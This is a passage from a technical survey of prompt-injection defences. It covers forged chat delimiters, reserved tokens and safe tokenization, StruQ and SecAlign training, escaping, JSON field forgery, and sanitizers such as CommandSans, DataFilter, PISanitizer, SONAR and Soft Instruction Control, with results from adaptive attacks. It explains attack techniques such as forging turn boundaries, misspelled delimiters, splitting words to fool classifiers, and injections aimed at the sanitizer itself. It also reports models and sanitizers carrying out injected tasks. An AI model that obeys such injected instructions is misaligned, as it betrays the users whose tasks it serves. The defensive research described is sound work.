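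DOMPurify, a popular JavaScript library, avoids some of these problems by running in the visitor's browser and using the browser's own parser. Heiderich, Späth and Schwenk (2017) add in *DOMPurify* that some text never reaches a server in readable form, for example because it is encrypted, so a server can't sanitize it.

However, using the same parser twice doesn't guarantee the same tree. By default DOMPurify returns text, which the site then assigns to innerHTML, so the browser parses it again. SonarSource's *mXSS the vulnerability hiding in your code* lists DOMPurify, Mozilla's bleach and Google's Caja among the sanitizers that attackers have bypassed with mutation XSS, and says such bypasses affected Google Search. DOMPurify's developers have patched bypasses as researchers reported them, but each patch dealt only with particular differences between the two trees.

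A more complete solution is to skip the second parse. DOMPurify can return the cleaned tree instead of text, and the site can insert that tree directly into the page, so the browser uses the same tree that DOMPurify checked.

Browsers have begun to offer this as a built-in function, setHTML, part of the new Sanitizer API. Klein and colleagues argued for such a function in their 2022 survey of faulty sanitizers. A website calls setHTML on the element that should receive the text. The browser parses the text by the rules for that element, removes the unwanted parts and inserts the remaining tree there.

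Frederik Braun of Mozilla, who worked on the Sanitizer API specification, originally wanted a function that returned cleaned text. In *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()*, he explains why the designers abandoned that idea. The browser would have parsed the text twice, and a developer could have put the result in a different kind of element from the one it was cleaned for. setHTML returns nothing, so developers can't misuse the cleaned text in this way.

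Firefox 148, released on February 24, 2026, was the first browser to include the standardized Sanitizer API, according to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*. The support table in web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* lists Chrome and Edge from version 146 and no support in Safari. Web Platform DX's *Sanitizer API* lists only Firefox, probably because that page is older. Sites with Safari users therefore still need a library such as DOMPurify.

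Developers can also lose the benefit of setHTML by handling the text carelessly afterwards. For example, if a site displays an email with setHTML but then copies it into a reply with innerHTML, the browser writes out the tree and parses it a second time. The site should use setHTML for the reply too, or copy the tree directly.

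## Removing chat delimiters from text sent to a language model

Because chat delimiters are fixed strings, a filter can remove every one of them from text sent to a language model. But the model may also treat text that only resembles a delimiter as a real one, and no list covers all such text.

### How delimiters become reserved tokens

A chat template is a fixed pattern that turns a conversation into a single text. It puts one delimiter before the system's instructions, another before the user's message, and so on. Many templates also have delimiters for tool calls, such as a web search, and for their results.

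A program called a tokenizer then converts the text into a sequence of numbers, one for each token. The tokenizer reserves some tokens for delimiters. The model looks up a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each token and works only with those vectors.

In the Qwen3 models, for example, the delimiter that opens a turn is twelve characters long, and the tokenizer normally converts it into one reserved token. It could also split the same characters into six ordinary tokens, as Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. The two versions look identical in a log, but the model receives different input. Zhan and colleagues suggest that models learn to expect new instructions after a reserved token because these tokens appear in training only at real boundaries between turns.

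Tokenizers usually look for delimiters in all of their input, including documents the application fetched. An attacker who puts the right strings in a document can therefore end one turn and start another, and the forged boundary consists of the same tokens as a real one. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, publish these strings with the template. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested the tokenizers of 256 popular chat models and found that all of them converted delimiters in a user's message into reserved tokens.

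### StruQ's filter

StruQ, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, combines a filter with special training. It takes the developer's instruction and the untrusted data as separate inputs, and a program called the front end assembles them into one text.

StruQ's front end is based on an existing format that introduces each part with three hash marks, the word "instruction", "input" or "response", and a colon. It replaces these with five reserved tokens: one for the hash marks, one for each of the three words and one for the colon. Before adding the data, the front end deletes the strings for all five tokens from it. It also deletes any two hash marks in a row, because attackers had some success using them in place of the reserved token for hash marks.

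The filter deletes these six strings one after another and repeats until nothing changes. The proof for deletion loops applies here, so the final text contains none of the six strings, however deeply an attacker nests them.

This guarantee is more useful for chat delimiters than for HTML. A browser may run a script whose tags the filter didn't recognize, but a tokenizer produces a reserved token only where it finds the matching string. Data that contains none of the five strings therefore can't produce any of the five tokens.

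As with web filters, the text must not change between the filter and the tokenizer, and the front end must filter all the data together. A developer who runs both the front end and the tokenizer can meet these conditions.

Tests suggest that exact matching is enough to keep reserved tokens out. Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 altered delimiters with, for example, different capitalization, extra spaces or Unicode variants. Without a defense, 27.3% still produced a reserved token. Filters that searched for the exact strings blocked all of them.

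StruQ's filter can damage harmless text, though. It deletes pairs of hash marks, so a second-level Markdown heading, which starts with two, becomes ordinary text. A third-level heading starts with three, so the filter leaves one and turns it into a top-level heading.

### Training the model to ignore instructions in the data

The filter does nothing about an ordinary sentence that tells the model to ignore its task. For this StruQ relies on training. Chen and colleagues started with models that could continue a text but had not yet learned to follow instructions. They trained them on examples consisting of an instruction, usually some data, and a good answer:

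- Half of the examples stayed as they were.
- In a quarter, the researchers added an instruction from another example to the end of the data.
- In the remaining quarter, they put fake delimiters and a fake answer before the added instruction, as if the model had already finished its first task.

The correct answer was always the answer to the original instruction, so the models learned to ignore instructions in the data.

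The new reserved tokens also needed vectors. Training was not enough to learn the vectors from scratch, so the researchers started each token with the vector of the text it replaced, such as the ordinary word "instruction" for the "instruction" token.

### What StruQ stopped

The researchers tested StruQ on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, two small models from 2023. They used 208 examples and added to the end of the data, the position most favorable to an attacker, an instruction to print a certain word. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model followed the added instruction.

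| Attack | Llama-7B | Llama-7B with StruQ | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Fake answer with unrelated delimiters | 29% | 0% | 71% | 0% |
| Fake answer with the real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Wording refined by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text optimized against the model itself | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

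Attacks that forged the real delimiters succeeded almost every time against the original models and never against those with StruQ. StruQ barely affected the quality of the models' ordinary answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama's answers beat a reference model's 67.2% of the time without StruQ and 67.6% with it, while Mistral's rate fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

The attack in the last row, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string of characters that makes the attacker's preferred answer more likely. It queries the model about 256,000 times per example and needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it is closer to a worst case than to a typical attack. The resulting string usually looks like gibberish. It doesn't need a delimiter, so repeating the filter can't stop it.

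### Delimiters that are nearly right

Chen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. They made nine variants of the original text delimiters by changing the number of hash marks or the capitalization, leaving out a space or the colon, or misspelling a word or replacing it with a similar one.

The filter stopped only one of the nine. On models without StruQ, the other eight succeeded between 61% and 93% of the time, often about as well as the real delimiters. On models with StruQ, none succeeded more than 1% of the time.

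The list therefore covers every delimiter the tokenizer recognizes, but not every string the model might read as one. Without StruQ's training, a model treats many strings that aren't in its template as boundaries, and a developer couldn't list every misspelling and synonym. The training closed this gap, but the filter was still necessary because the researchers say that forged reserved tokens would have worked without it.

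The reserved tokens made less difference to security in these tests. The researchers also trained a version that kept the ordinary text delimiters, with a filter for repeated hash marks. The strongest delimiter attack succeeded 1% of the time against both versions. Using reserved tokens for every part of the delimiters gave slightly better answers, with a win rate of 67.6% compared with 66.0%.

### SecAlign and later attacks

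When an input x contains an attack, StruQ trains the model to minimize −log p(y₁ | x), where y₁ is the answer to the developer's instruction. This makes y₁ more likely, but the model is never shown the attacker's answer, y₂, as one to avoid. Because a language model can give so many different answers, making y₁ more likely may do little to make y₂ less likely.

In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) trained models on both answers. Their method minimizes

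−log σ( β · [ log( p(y₁ | x) / p₀(y₁ | x) ) − log( p(y₂ | x) / p₀(y₂ | x) ) ] )

Here p is the probability under the model in training, and p₀ is the probability under the original model. σ maps any number to a number between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The value falls when the right answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong one than it was in the original model.

In tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the strongest attacks succeeded 27% of the time against StruQ and 1% against SecAlign. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the rates were 45% and 8%.

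Others then found stronger attacks. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that adaptive versions of GCG further weakened both defenses. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) studied agents, systems in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, and found that attacks on an agent's choice of tools still had high success rates against both. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes an attack that uses the model's attention heads, the parts that relate tokens to one another, and reports that StruQ was much weaker against it than SecAlign.

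A newer version, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), puts the injected instructions at random positions in the training data instead of always at the end. It also trains on the original model's answers, so that the model's other behavior changes less.

### HTML escaping in prompt templates

Many developers don't train their own models, and some write prompts with tools made for web pages. One such tool is Handlebars, which inserts values into a template. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for building applications on language models, supports it.

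By default, Handlebars escapes characters with a special meaning in HTML, such as "<" and ">", but a developer can also insert the text unchanged. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) examined whether escaping also protects the boundaries between roles in a prompt.

Whether escaping changes a delimiter depends on the characters it contains. Escaping changed every delimiter in three formats built from angle brackets, but none in two formats that use a role name with a colon or a Markdown heading. The Llama 2 format mixes angle and square brackets, and escaping left a third of its delimiters unchanged.

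Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials on four models, using 16 scenarios. The results for GPT-4o mini show the pattern most clearly. These are the rates at which it abandoned its task and followed the injected instruction:

| Delimiters in the attack | Inserted unchanged | Escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 format (angle brackets) | 56% | 12% |
| XML-style tags (angle brackets) | 94% | 75% |
| ChatML format (angle brackets) | 15% | 10% |
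| Llama 2 format (mixed) | 33% | 0% |
| Role name and colon | 100% | 100% |
| Markdown heading | 88% | 88% |
| None | 88% | 90% |

Escaping helped only where it changed the delimiters. Repeating it would not have protected the last two formats, because escaping leaves the characters in their delimiters unchanged. The bottom row shows that the attacker often didn't need delimiters.

Averaged over all formats, escaping lowered GPT-4o mini's rate from 68% to 54% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 97% to 91%. GPT-4.1 mini's drop from 96% to 94% could be due to chance, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 0%. When the injected instruction asked for a secret instead, escaping made no clear difference for any model.

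The differences between individual formats are uncertain because each rests on only 16 scenarios. Rashidi also sent the delimiters as ordinary text, so they didn't become reserved tokens. Where a tokenizer does convert them to reserved tokens, escaping the right characters would probably help more. Rashidi recommends leaving escaping on and adding a defense designed for the chat format in use.

### Deleting everything that could be a delimiter

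Applications also use delimiters within the data. An email program might return messages in JSON, a format that uses quotation marks and braces to separate fields such as the sender and the body. An attacker can write an email whose body looks like the end of one message and the start of another, supposedly from someone the user trusts.

The email program puts a backslash before each quotation mark in the body, so ordinary software reads the mark as plain text. A language model may still treat it as a delimiter. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks using forged JSON fields succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time. With GPT-5.2, the attack worked about as well when the researchers replaced the quotation marks with unrelated characters.

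Because many characters can serve as delimiters, the researchers built a sanitizer that deleted a wide range of them, including quotation marks and brackets. They tested it on JSON and on simplified descriptions of web pages, to which the attacker adds a fake button. Utility here means the share of legitimate tasks the model completes correctly.

| Range across the six models | JSON | Web pages |
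|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no sanitizer | 31.3–43.3% | 33.3–100% |
| Attack success, with sanitizer | 0–3.0% | 0–26.7% |
| Utility, no sanitizer | 81.2–84.8% | 97.8–100% |
| Utility, with sanitizer | 67.9–72.3% | 67.2–80.6% |

The sanitizer stopped most attacks but also damaged web addresses, file paths and other text the models needed. A second pass would have changed nothing, as with any filter that deletes single characters.

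Adding a random six-character code to each JSON field name worked better. The attacker can't guess the code, so the model can recognize forged fields. Attack success fell to between 0% and 3.0%, while utility stayed between 74.1% and 83.9%. But in a test of a complete agent, the codes only reduced attack success from 49.1% to 28.7%. Many of the remaining attacks added a fake entry to a list, such as a payment to a bank statement, and the agent included it in its total without checking the code.

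Ordinary injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the same agent without additional defenses. Its model, GPT-5.2, had already learned to separate instructions from data, but this training doesn't teach it to tell trusted data from untrusted data.

### Tokenizing untrusted text without reserved tokens

The tokenizer can encode chat delimiters in untrusted text as ordinary tokens, so they don't need to be deleted. The text then can't produce a reserved token, and because every character stays in place, nothing can recombine.

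Hugging Face, whose software many developers use to run open-weight models, offers this as an option called `split_special_tokens`. OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, has a related setting, `disallowed_special`, which a service can use to reject text containing delimiters.

The Hugging Face option covers only tokens the model's developer has labeled "special". Many developers don't label the delimiters for tool calls and tool results this way, although tool results are a common source of untrusted text. Yang and colleagues found that, with the option on, 56.6% of the 256 tokenizers still produced some reserved tokens from a user's message. Zhan and colleagues found the same gap for tool or reasoning delimiters in 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models.

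Both groups propose a more complete method, in which the application tokenizes untrusted text with a copy of the tokenizer that lacks the table of delimiters, then adds the real delimiters directly as token numbers. A few tokenizers, such as Kimi-K2's, also keep reserved tokens in their ordinary vocabulary, so the application has to block those separately. When Zhan and colleagues ran 562 harmless tool results through their version, it produced the same tokens as the standard tokenizer.

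The application must then pass the token numbers to the model. If it converts them back into text and another program tokenizes that text normally, the forged delimiters become reserved tokens again, as in other decode-then-execute chains.

The method also preserves text about delimiters, such as a programmer's question about a chat template. Yang and colleagues gave five models 200 tasks that involved copying, counting or editing delimiters. The models got 59.9% right with the new method, 8.5% with standard tokenization and 2.2% when a filter deleted the delimiters. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was almost unchanged.

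How much protection this gives depends on the model and on where the attacker's text appears. Zhan and colleagues put identical forged delimiters in tool results and changed only how the tokenizer converted them. These are the success rates for attacks that tried to make an agent use a harmful tool:

| Model | Reserved tokens | Ordinary tokens | Plain role names instead of delimiters |
|---|---|---|---|
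| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

The researchers checked that the drop was not due only to the longer token sequence. Qwen3-8B could often still recognize the forged turn by reasoning about the text. The rate for ordinary tokens fell to 35.8% when the model's reasoning was switched off.

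Yang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they put the attack in a user's message and the system's instructions only described the task. A forged user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time with reserved tokens and 92.8% without them. Misspelled delimiters succeeded 93.0% of the time under every defense, because none of the defenses changed them. One likely reason for the smaller benefit is that user messages normally contain instructions, so an attacker has less need to forge a boundary there.

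The benefit was larger for some models when the system prompt also included an instruction to treat the user's message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, this warning reduced the success rate of a plain injected instruction to 4.1%, but a forged turn still worked 98.3% of the time. Removing the reserved tokens lowered the forged turn's success rate to 50.0%. Deleting the delimiters lowered it further, to 45.3%, probably because this also removed text that looked like a boundary.

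Keeping that text can even make an attack more effective. With the simpler instructions, forged system turns succeeded 46.9% of the time with reserved tokens and 68.0% without them. Forged tool results succeeded less often without the tokens, with the rate falling from 33.1% to 7.4%.

An attacker can also replace the real delimiters with alternative spellings. Zhan and colleagues tried more than 100 per model, none of which produced a reserved token. The best one brought the attack's success rate to within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the rate without the defense. Safe tokenization can guarantee which tokens untrusted text produces, but the model must still be trained not to follow instructions in that text.

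## Removing injected instructions from prose in one pass

Unlike chat delimiters, injected instructions are written in ordinary language, so no list can cover them. Between October 2025 and May 2026, four research groups published sanitizers that try to find and delete them: CommandSans, DataFilter, PISanitizer and SONAR. Each one cleans text that an application has fetched, such as an email or a web page, before the main language model reads it.

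### Why instructions are harder to delete than strings

Whether a sentence is an injected instruction depends on what the user asked for. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email containing a to-do list for the week. The items are commands, but they are harmless and the assistant may need them. An early version of DataFilter didn't receive the user's request. It stopped every attack in one benchmark, but only by deleting everything that looked like an instruction.

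The proof about deletion loops doesn't apply to removing injected instructions from prose, because it covers only text that the filter recognizes. If a filter leaves a paragraph unchanged, it may have failed to recognize an instruction in it.

Rejecting suspicious text also makes agents less useful. In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that stopped an agent whenever it suspected an attack. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as managing email, online banking and booking travel. The detector reduced the attack success rate to zero, but utility without any attack fell from 69% to 7% with GPT-4o.

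A sanitizer built on a language model may also obey the text it is supposed to clean. Das and colleagues found that an attacker could use the text to tell GPT-4 to skip certain passages when marking instructions. In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) examined a defense in which a language model paraphrases the text. In 82.7% of cases, the model carried out the injected task.

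Deletion can also leave something harmful behind. The sanitizer may miss part of an instruction, like the Perl filter that removes only the first "../". Or the text left after a deletion may join to form a new instruction, just as deleting "cat" from "ccatat" leaves "cat". Benchmarks can reveal either problem because they measure whether the main model does what the attacker wants after the cleaning. But their standard attacks are complete instructions, not pieces meant to join after a deletion.

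### CommandSans: tokens addressed to an AI

CommandSans identifies which tokens in a text belong to instructions to an AI system, then deletes them. It is supposed to keep instructions meant for people. If an email asks its recipient to send in an application and then asks the recipient's AI assistant to forward bank statements, CommandSans should delete only the second request.

The labels come from XLM-RoBERTa, a small language model that classifies text instead of generating it. Das and colleagues chose a model that can't follow instructions to make it harder for attackers to manipulate the sanitizer itself. They trained it on 4,000 harmless examples in which GPT-4 had marked the instructions to an AI. They also trained an extended version on more than 5,000 artificial tool outputs, many with injected instructions, and on text with random characters and HTML tags inserted.

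The extended version gave these results on AgentDojo:

| Main model | Attack success, without → with | Utility with no attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7% → 3.5% | 69.1% → 77.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% → 0.7% | 88.7% → 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% → 0.8% | 79.4% → 74.2% |

The changes in utility correspond to between four and eight of the 97 tasks, so some of them may be due to chance.

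The extra training didn't help everywhere. On BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables, news and code, the original version lowered GPT-4o's attack success rate from 57.1% to 13.8%, while the extended version lowered it only to 26.5%. For questions about code, the rate was 35.5% without a defense and at least 33% with either version. The researchers found that in these cases CommandSans had removed the malicious instructions but left the malicious code that came with them.

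Das and colleagues don't describe checking the cleaned text a second time or testing what the remaining pieces mean together. On SEP, a benchmark that adds a question or command to harmless text, the cleaned text matched the original harmless text exactly in 82% of cases. In the other 18%, CommandSans had left some of the added text, deleted some of the original, or both.

They also asked experts to attack an email agent protected by the original version. The experts had the source code, though not the trained model, and could see which parts of their emails the sanitizer deleted. Their attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 34.4% without the defense. Two kinds of attack worked:

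- Some attackers broke up words with punctuation. The classifier missed the words, but the agent's model could still read them. As with the split "javascript" on MySpace, the last program to read the text joined the pieces.
- One attacker presented the request as a set of compliance rules instead of a direct instruction.

Das and colleagues report that the extended version stopped all successful attacks of the first kind and that only one of 360 submissions succeeded in the second way. This is hard to reconcile with their 1.7% success rate for the extended version, or about six submissions.

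### DataFilter: a model that rewrites the text

DataFilter, a version of the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B, receives the user's request and the fetched text, then outputs the text without the injected instructions. Wang and colleagues trained it on about 19,000 harmless examples and on copies of them with an instruction inserted from another example. The correct output was always the text without the insertion.

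Unlike the other three sanitizers, DataFilter can add text as well as delete it. Early versions sometimes made up a continuation after removing an injection, or repeated the text endlessly. The researchers dealt with the first problem by training on texts that end abruptly, and with the second by adding a special token to mark the end of the cleaned text.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the most successful of four attacks worked 42.5% of the time without DataFilter. With it, no attack worked more than 1.2% of the time, and utility fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. On SEP with Llama-3.1-8B as the main model, six kinds of attack succeeded 69% to 95% of the time without the filter and 2.4% to 4.6% with it.

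Wang and colleagues describe no second check of DataFilter's output and no test of what the remaining pieces mean together. This omission matters most for structured data. When a tool returns JSON, DataFilter cleans each field name and value separately, because rewriting the whole text sometimes produced invalid JSON, and then puts them back together. Joining two clean strings can produce a forbidden word, and DataFilter doesn't check whether the reassembled text contains an injected instruction formed in a similar way.

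Other researchers got weaker results with DataFilter. In tests by Datta and colleagues on BIPIA, attacks still succeeded between 12% and 40.5% of the time, depending on the task. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, tested it on documents thousands of tokens long. Even without an attack, DataFilter reduced the main model's accuracy at finding the right passage among 30 from 100% to 33%. Both groups were promoting competing sanitizers, and DataFilter was meant for shorter texts, but the results suggest that its good scores don't extend to every kind of input.

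### PISanitizer: tokens that attract attention

Most defenses try to stop a model from following injected instructions. PISanitizer makes a separate model follow them and observes which tokens influence it. This takes four steps:

1. Llama-3.1-8B reads the text with a prompt to do whatever the text says, and produces a single token.
2. PISanitizer gives each token k in the text a score, s(k) = max over l of (1/H) Σₕ a(k, l, h). Here a(k, l, h) is the attention that the new token pays to token k in attention head h of layer l, and H is the number of heads per layer. The score is therefore the average attention in the layer where that average is highest.
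3. It smooths the scores along the text, finds the peaks and merges peaks that are close together into groups.
4. It deletes the group with the highest score if that score is above a threshold, set at 0.01.

The idea is that an attacker can't easily make an injected instruction both influential and hard to find, because an instruction that strongly influences a model should also attract a lot of attention.

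PISanitizer is the only one of the four that runs again on its own output, repeating its steps until a pass deletes nothing, up to a limit of five passes. If the fifth pass still deletes something, the text goes to the main model anyway, whereas Django's strip_tags raises an error when it reaches its limit. A pass that deletes nothing only means that no group of tokens scored above the threshold.

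Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on six datasets from LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, with seven main models including GPT-5. An attack that combined several common techniques never succeeded more than 2% of the time. On clean documents, PISanitizer deleted less than one token on average and left Llama-3.1-8B's utility unchanged.

PISanitizer removed 90% of the injected tokens on average. The researchers concluded from the low attack success rate that the remaining tokens were ineffective, but they didn't separately test what those tokens mean when read together.

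Another experiment shows that leftover text can do damage even when it isn't an instruction. The attacker added both an instruction and data for it to work on. PISanitizer lowered the attack success rate from 75% to zero, but utility recovered only to 67%, compared with 76% without an attack. The researchers attribute the gap to the attacker's data, which stayed in the text. For the same reason, PISanitizer can't stop an attacker who gives no instruction and only states something false, for example that a malicious software package is the best one available.

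On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 48% to 3%, but utility without an attack also fell, from 82% to 71%. Of the 13 tasks affected, 11 depended on a legitimate instruction in the data, such as a request in a bill to pay a certain account. No sanitizer could determine from the bill's text alone whether the account belongs to the right person.

### SONAR: sentences that don't fit the request

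SONAR deletes whole sentences. It uses a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one sentence implies another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Such a model doesn't generate text, so it can't carry out an instruction in its input.

Datta and colleagues define the alignment of a sentence u with a sentence v as

align(u, v) = p(u entails v) − p(u contradicts v)

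For the user's request I and each sentence Sᵢ in the fetched text, SONAR then calculates

- aᵢ = align(I, Sᵢ), which is low if the request conflicts with the sentence
- cᵢ = p(Sᵢ contradicts I), which is high if the sentence tries to override the request
- qᵢ = z(cᵢ) + z(−aᵢ), where z is the number of standard deviations from the average for that text

SONAR treats a sentence as a "seed" if its qᵢ is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average or if the model classifies it as a command. It adds neighboring sentences that fit the request poorly and deletes everything from the first of these sentences to the last. It also deletes nearby sentences with strong entailment links to a seed, then joins the rest in the original order.

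SONAR also deletes a harmless sentence between two suspicious ones, because the researchers considered a misleading leftover fragment worse than a lost sentence.

In tests on 208 examples from the AlpacaFarm benchmark with five main models, attacks succeeded 33% to 98% of the time without SONAR and at most 2.4% of the time with it. On BIPIA, SONAR lowered the success rates for four types of task from 26.5–83% to 0–15%, with code again the highest. On clean text, it lowered the models' average score for doing the user's task by 4.3 percentage points.

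Part of that loss comes from SONAR's design, which always deletes at least one sentence from a text that has two or more, even if the text is harmless. Datta and colleagues describe no second check. Repeating SONAR until nothing changes wouldn't work, because it would reduce every text to a single sentence.

Of the four groups, this one came closest to testing the meaning of the text that remains. In one experiment, they deleted only the seeds, the most suspicious sentences, and left the surrounding sentences in place. Attacks that told the model to ignore its instructions then succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the full system. So the rest of an attack can still work after a sanitizer removes those sentences.

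In another experiment, the researchers split the malicious instruction into pieces and put harmless sentences between them. The full system kept the attack success rate below 1%. The main model did worse at the user's task than it did under most other attacks, which the researchers attribute to the inserted sentences rather than to SONAR. The experiment did not test whether SONAR's deletions could themselves create an instruction.

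SONAR occasionally leaves behind text that causes the main model to treat its task as already finished. This may be one reason Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B scored only 60% to 63% on the user's task on attacked text that SONAR had cleaned, compared with 86% and 90% on clean text.

### Perfect scores on weak tests

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) showed in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that a sanitizer needs no special training to do well on the usual benchmarks. No attack got past their Sanitizer on AgentDojo. The Sanitizer is one of the paper's "firewalls", filters placed between an agent and its tools. It is a language model prompted to rewrite each tool output without suspicious instructions. It rewrites the output once, unlike Soft Instruction Control, which repeats its rewriting.

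This table compares it with the three other sanitizers tested on AgentDojo, all with GPT-4o as the main model:

| Sanitizer | Attack success, without → with | Utility with no attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| CommandSans (extended) | 34.7% → 3.5% | 69.1% → 77.3% |
| DataFilter (highest of four attacks) | 42.5% → 1.2% | 81.4% → 79.4% |
| PISanitizer | 48% → 3% | 82% → 71% |
| Sanitizer | 57.7% → 0% | 83.0% → 74.1% |

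The success rate without any defense ranges from 35% to 58%, even though the benchmark and the main model have the same names each time. The set-ups clearly differed, so the table can't show which sanitizer is best.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that such results reflect flaws in the benchmarks more than the strength of the defenses. Many of the attacks use fixed phrases and conspicuous formatting that a language model easily spots. The researchers also found errors in the tests. Agent Security Bench, for example, gave the agent the attacker's tools even if the agent hadn't selected them. Correcting this reduced the success rate of attacks on an undefended agent from more than 70% to 9%.

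They then attacked their own Sanitizer in three stages, using AgentDojo's tasks for the workplace chat program Slack. Each stage tried only the cases in which the earlier ones had failed:

| Stage | Additional successes against the Sanitizer | Additional successes against PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|
| Existing attacks | 0% | 8% |
| Injections disguised as trusted information, sometimes with an obvious decoy | 12.5% | 64% |
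| Attacks that a language model refined using knowledge of the defense | 17.5% | 3.5% |
| Total | 30% | 75.5% |

PromptArmor asks a language model to identify the injected text and deletes the matching passage. The researchers think the Sanitizer did better because it rewrites the whole output and explains what it removed. Even so, a defense with a perfect score on the benchmark failed in almost a third of cases against attacks designed to defeat it.

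### Attackers who adapt to the defense

The same gap appears for many other defenses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers from a model). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses.

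Each attack repeatedly tried a text, measured how well it worked and used the result to improve the next one. Some used gradients, the model's internal calculations of how each change affects the output. Others used reinforcement learning or a search in which a language model suggested changes to the best texts so far. More than 500 people took part in an online competition, and human attackers succeeded in every scenario.

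Two of the defenses left the data in place and changed the prompt around it. One marked part of the text with special delimiters, and the other repeated the user's request after the data. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the search succeeded against each more than 95% of the time.

Wang and colleagues tried the same kind of search on DataFilter. The search succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 100% without a defense and 93% to 99% against four other defenses. Some of the successful texts were worded as a necessary step in the user's task. Attacks the researchers had written by hand, including some addressed directly to the filter, succeeded at most 1% of the time. That low rate therefore reflected which attacks they had thought of more than how strong the filter was.

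The results of adaptive tests on PISanitizer and SONAR call for caution. Geng and colleagues tried six attacks on PISanitizer, including repeated instructions, filler between the words and text optimized to attract less attention. None succeeded more than 4% of the time. Datta and colleagues optimized text to look less contradictory to SONAR, and it succeeded at most 1.9% of the time. But the optimized attacks in both studies relied on gradients. Nasr and colleagues consider gradients unreliable for language models and recommend methods that work directly on the wording, such as the search that defeated DataFilter.

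### Does it help to make attacks more expensive?

The defenders reply that a sanitizer can be useful even if it can be broken. Bhagwatkar and colleagues note that getting past their Sanitizer took a much stronger attacker and far more resources. Wang and colleagues call the search attack an unrealistic worst case because it assumes the attacker knows the system and its defenses. They present DataFilter as a practical defense for the short and medium term. It adds less than a tenth of a cent and about half a second to an average AgentDojo task.

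Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can be secure because of the computation needed to break it, as encryption is, but only if that computation is beyond current technology. They don't consider a defense secure in this sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. They also say they aimed to find out whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort that would take, so their success rates don't contradict the claim that sanitizers make attacks require more effort.

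How well the extra computing deters an attacker depends on the target. A day of computing may deter someone who wants to manipulate a single product summary, but not someone who could redirect a company's payments. It also deters less if the attacker can use the same text against many users of the same assistant instead of repeating the search for each victim.

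## Rewriting prose several times and what the end point proves

CommandSans, DataFilter and SONAR each clean a text once. *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense* (Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) presents Soft Instruction Control (SIC), which can rewrite a text several times and stops the agent if the result still seems to contain an instruction. This resembles the loop that deletes "cat" until nothing changes. That loop's result can't contain "cat", but the same proof doesn't work for rewriting prose, so a text can go through many passes and still contain an injected instruction.

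### How Soft Instruction Control works

SIC cleans the text that an agent fetches, such as an email or a bank statement, before the agent's main model reads it:

1. SIC adds dummy instructions to the text. It knows their exact wording.
2. A language model rewrites the text to get rid of instructions. It can mask each one with a placeholder, rephrase it as a statement or delete it.
3. SIC checks whether the dummy instructions are gone. If one is still there, the rewriting has failed and the agent halts.
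4. A language model answers yes or no to the question of whether the rewritten text contains an instruction. SIC can ask this about the whole text and about each of several chunks.
5. If any answer is yes, the agent halts. Otherwise it receives the cleaned text.

The dummy instruction is there because an attacker's text can also include instructions to the rewriter. One attack that Walter and colleagues tested includes an instruction not to change anything in the message. A rewriter that obeys may also leave the dummy in place, which exposes the failure. If the dummy disappears, this shows only that the rewriter removed that particular instruction, and it might still miss one worded differently.

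Testing chunks helps for a similar reason. An attacker can surround an instruction with text meant to make the detector classify the whole input as harmless, but a single chunk may contain the instruction without that text.

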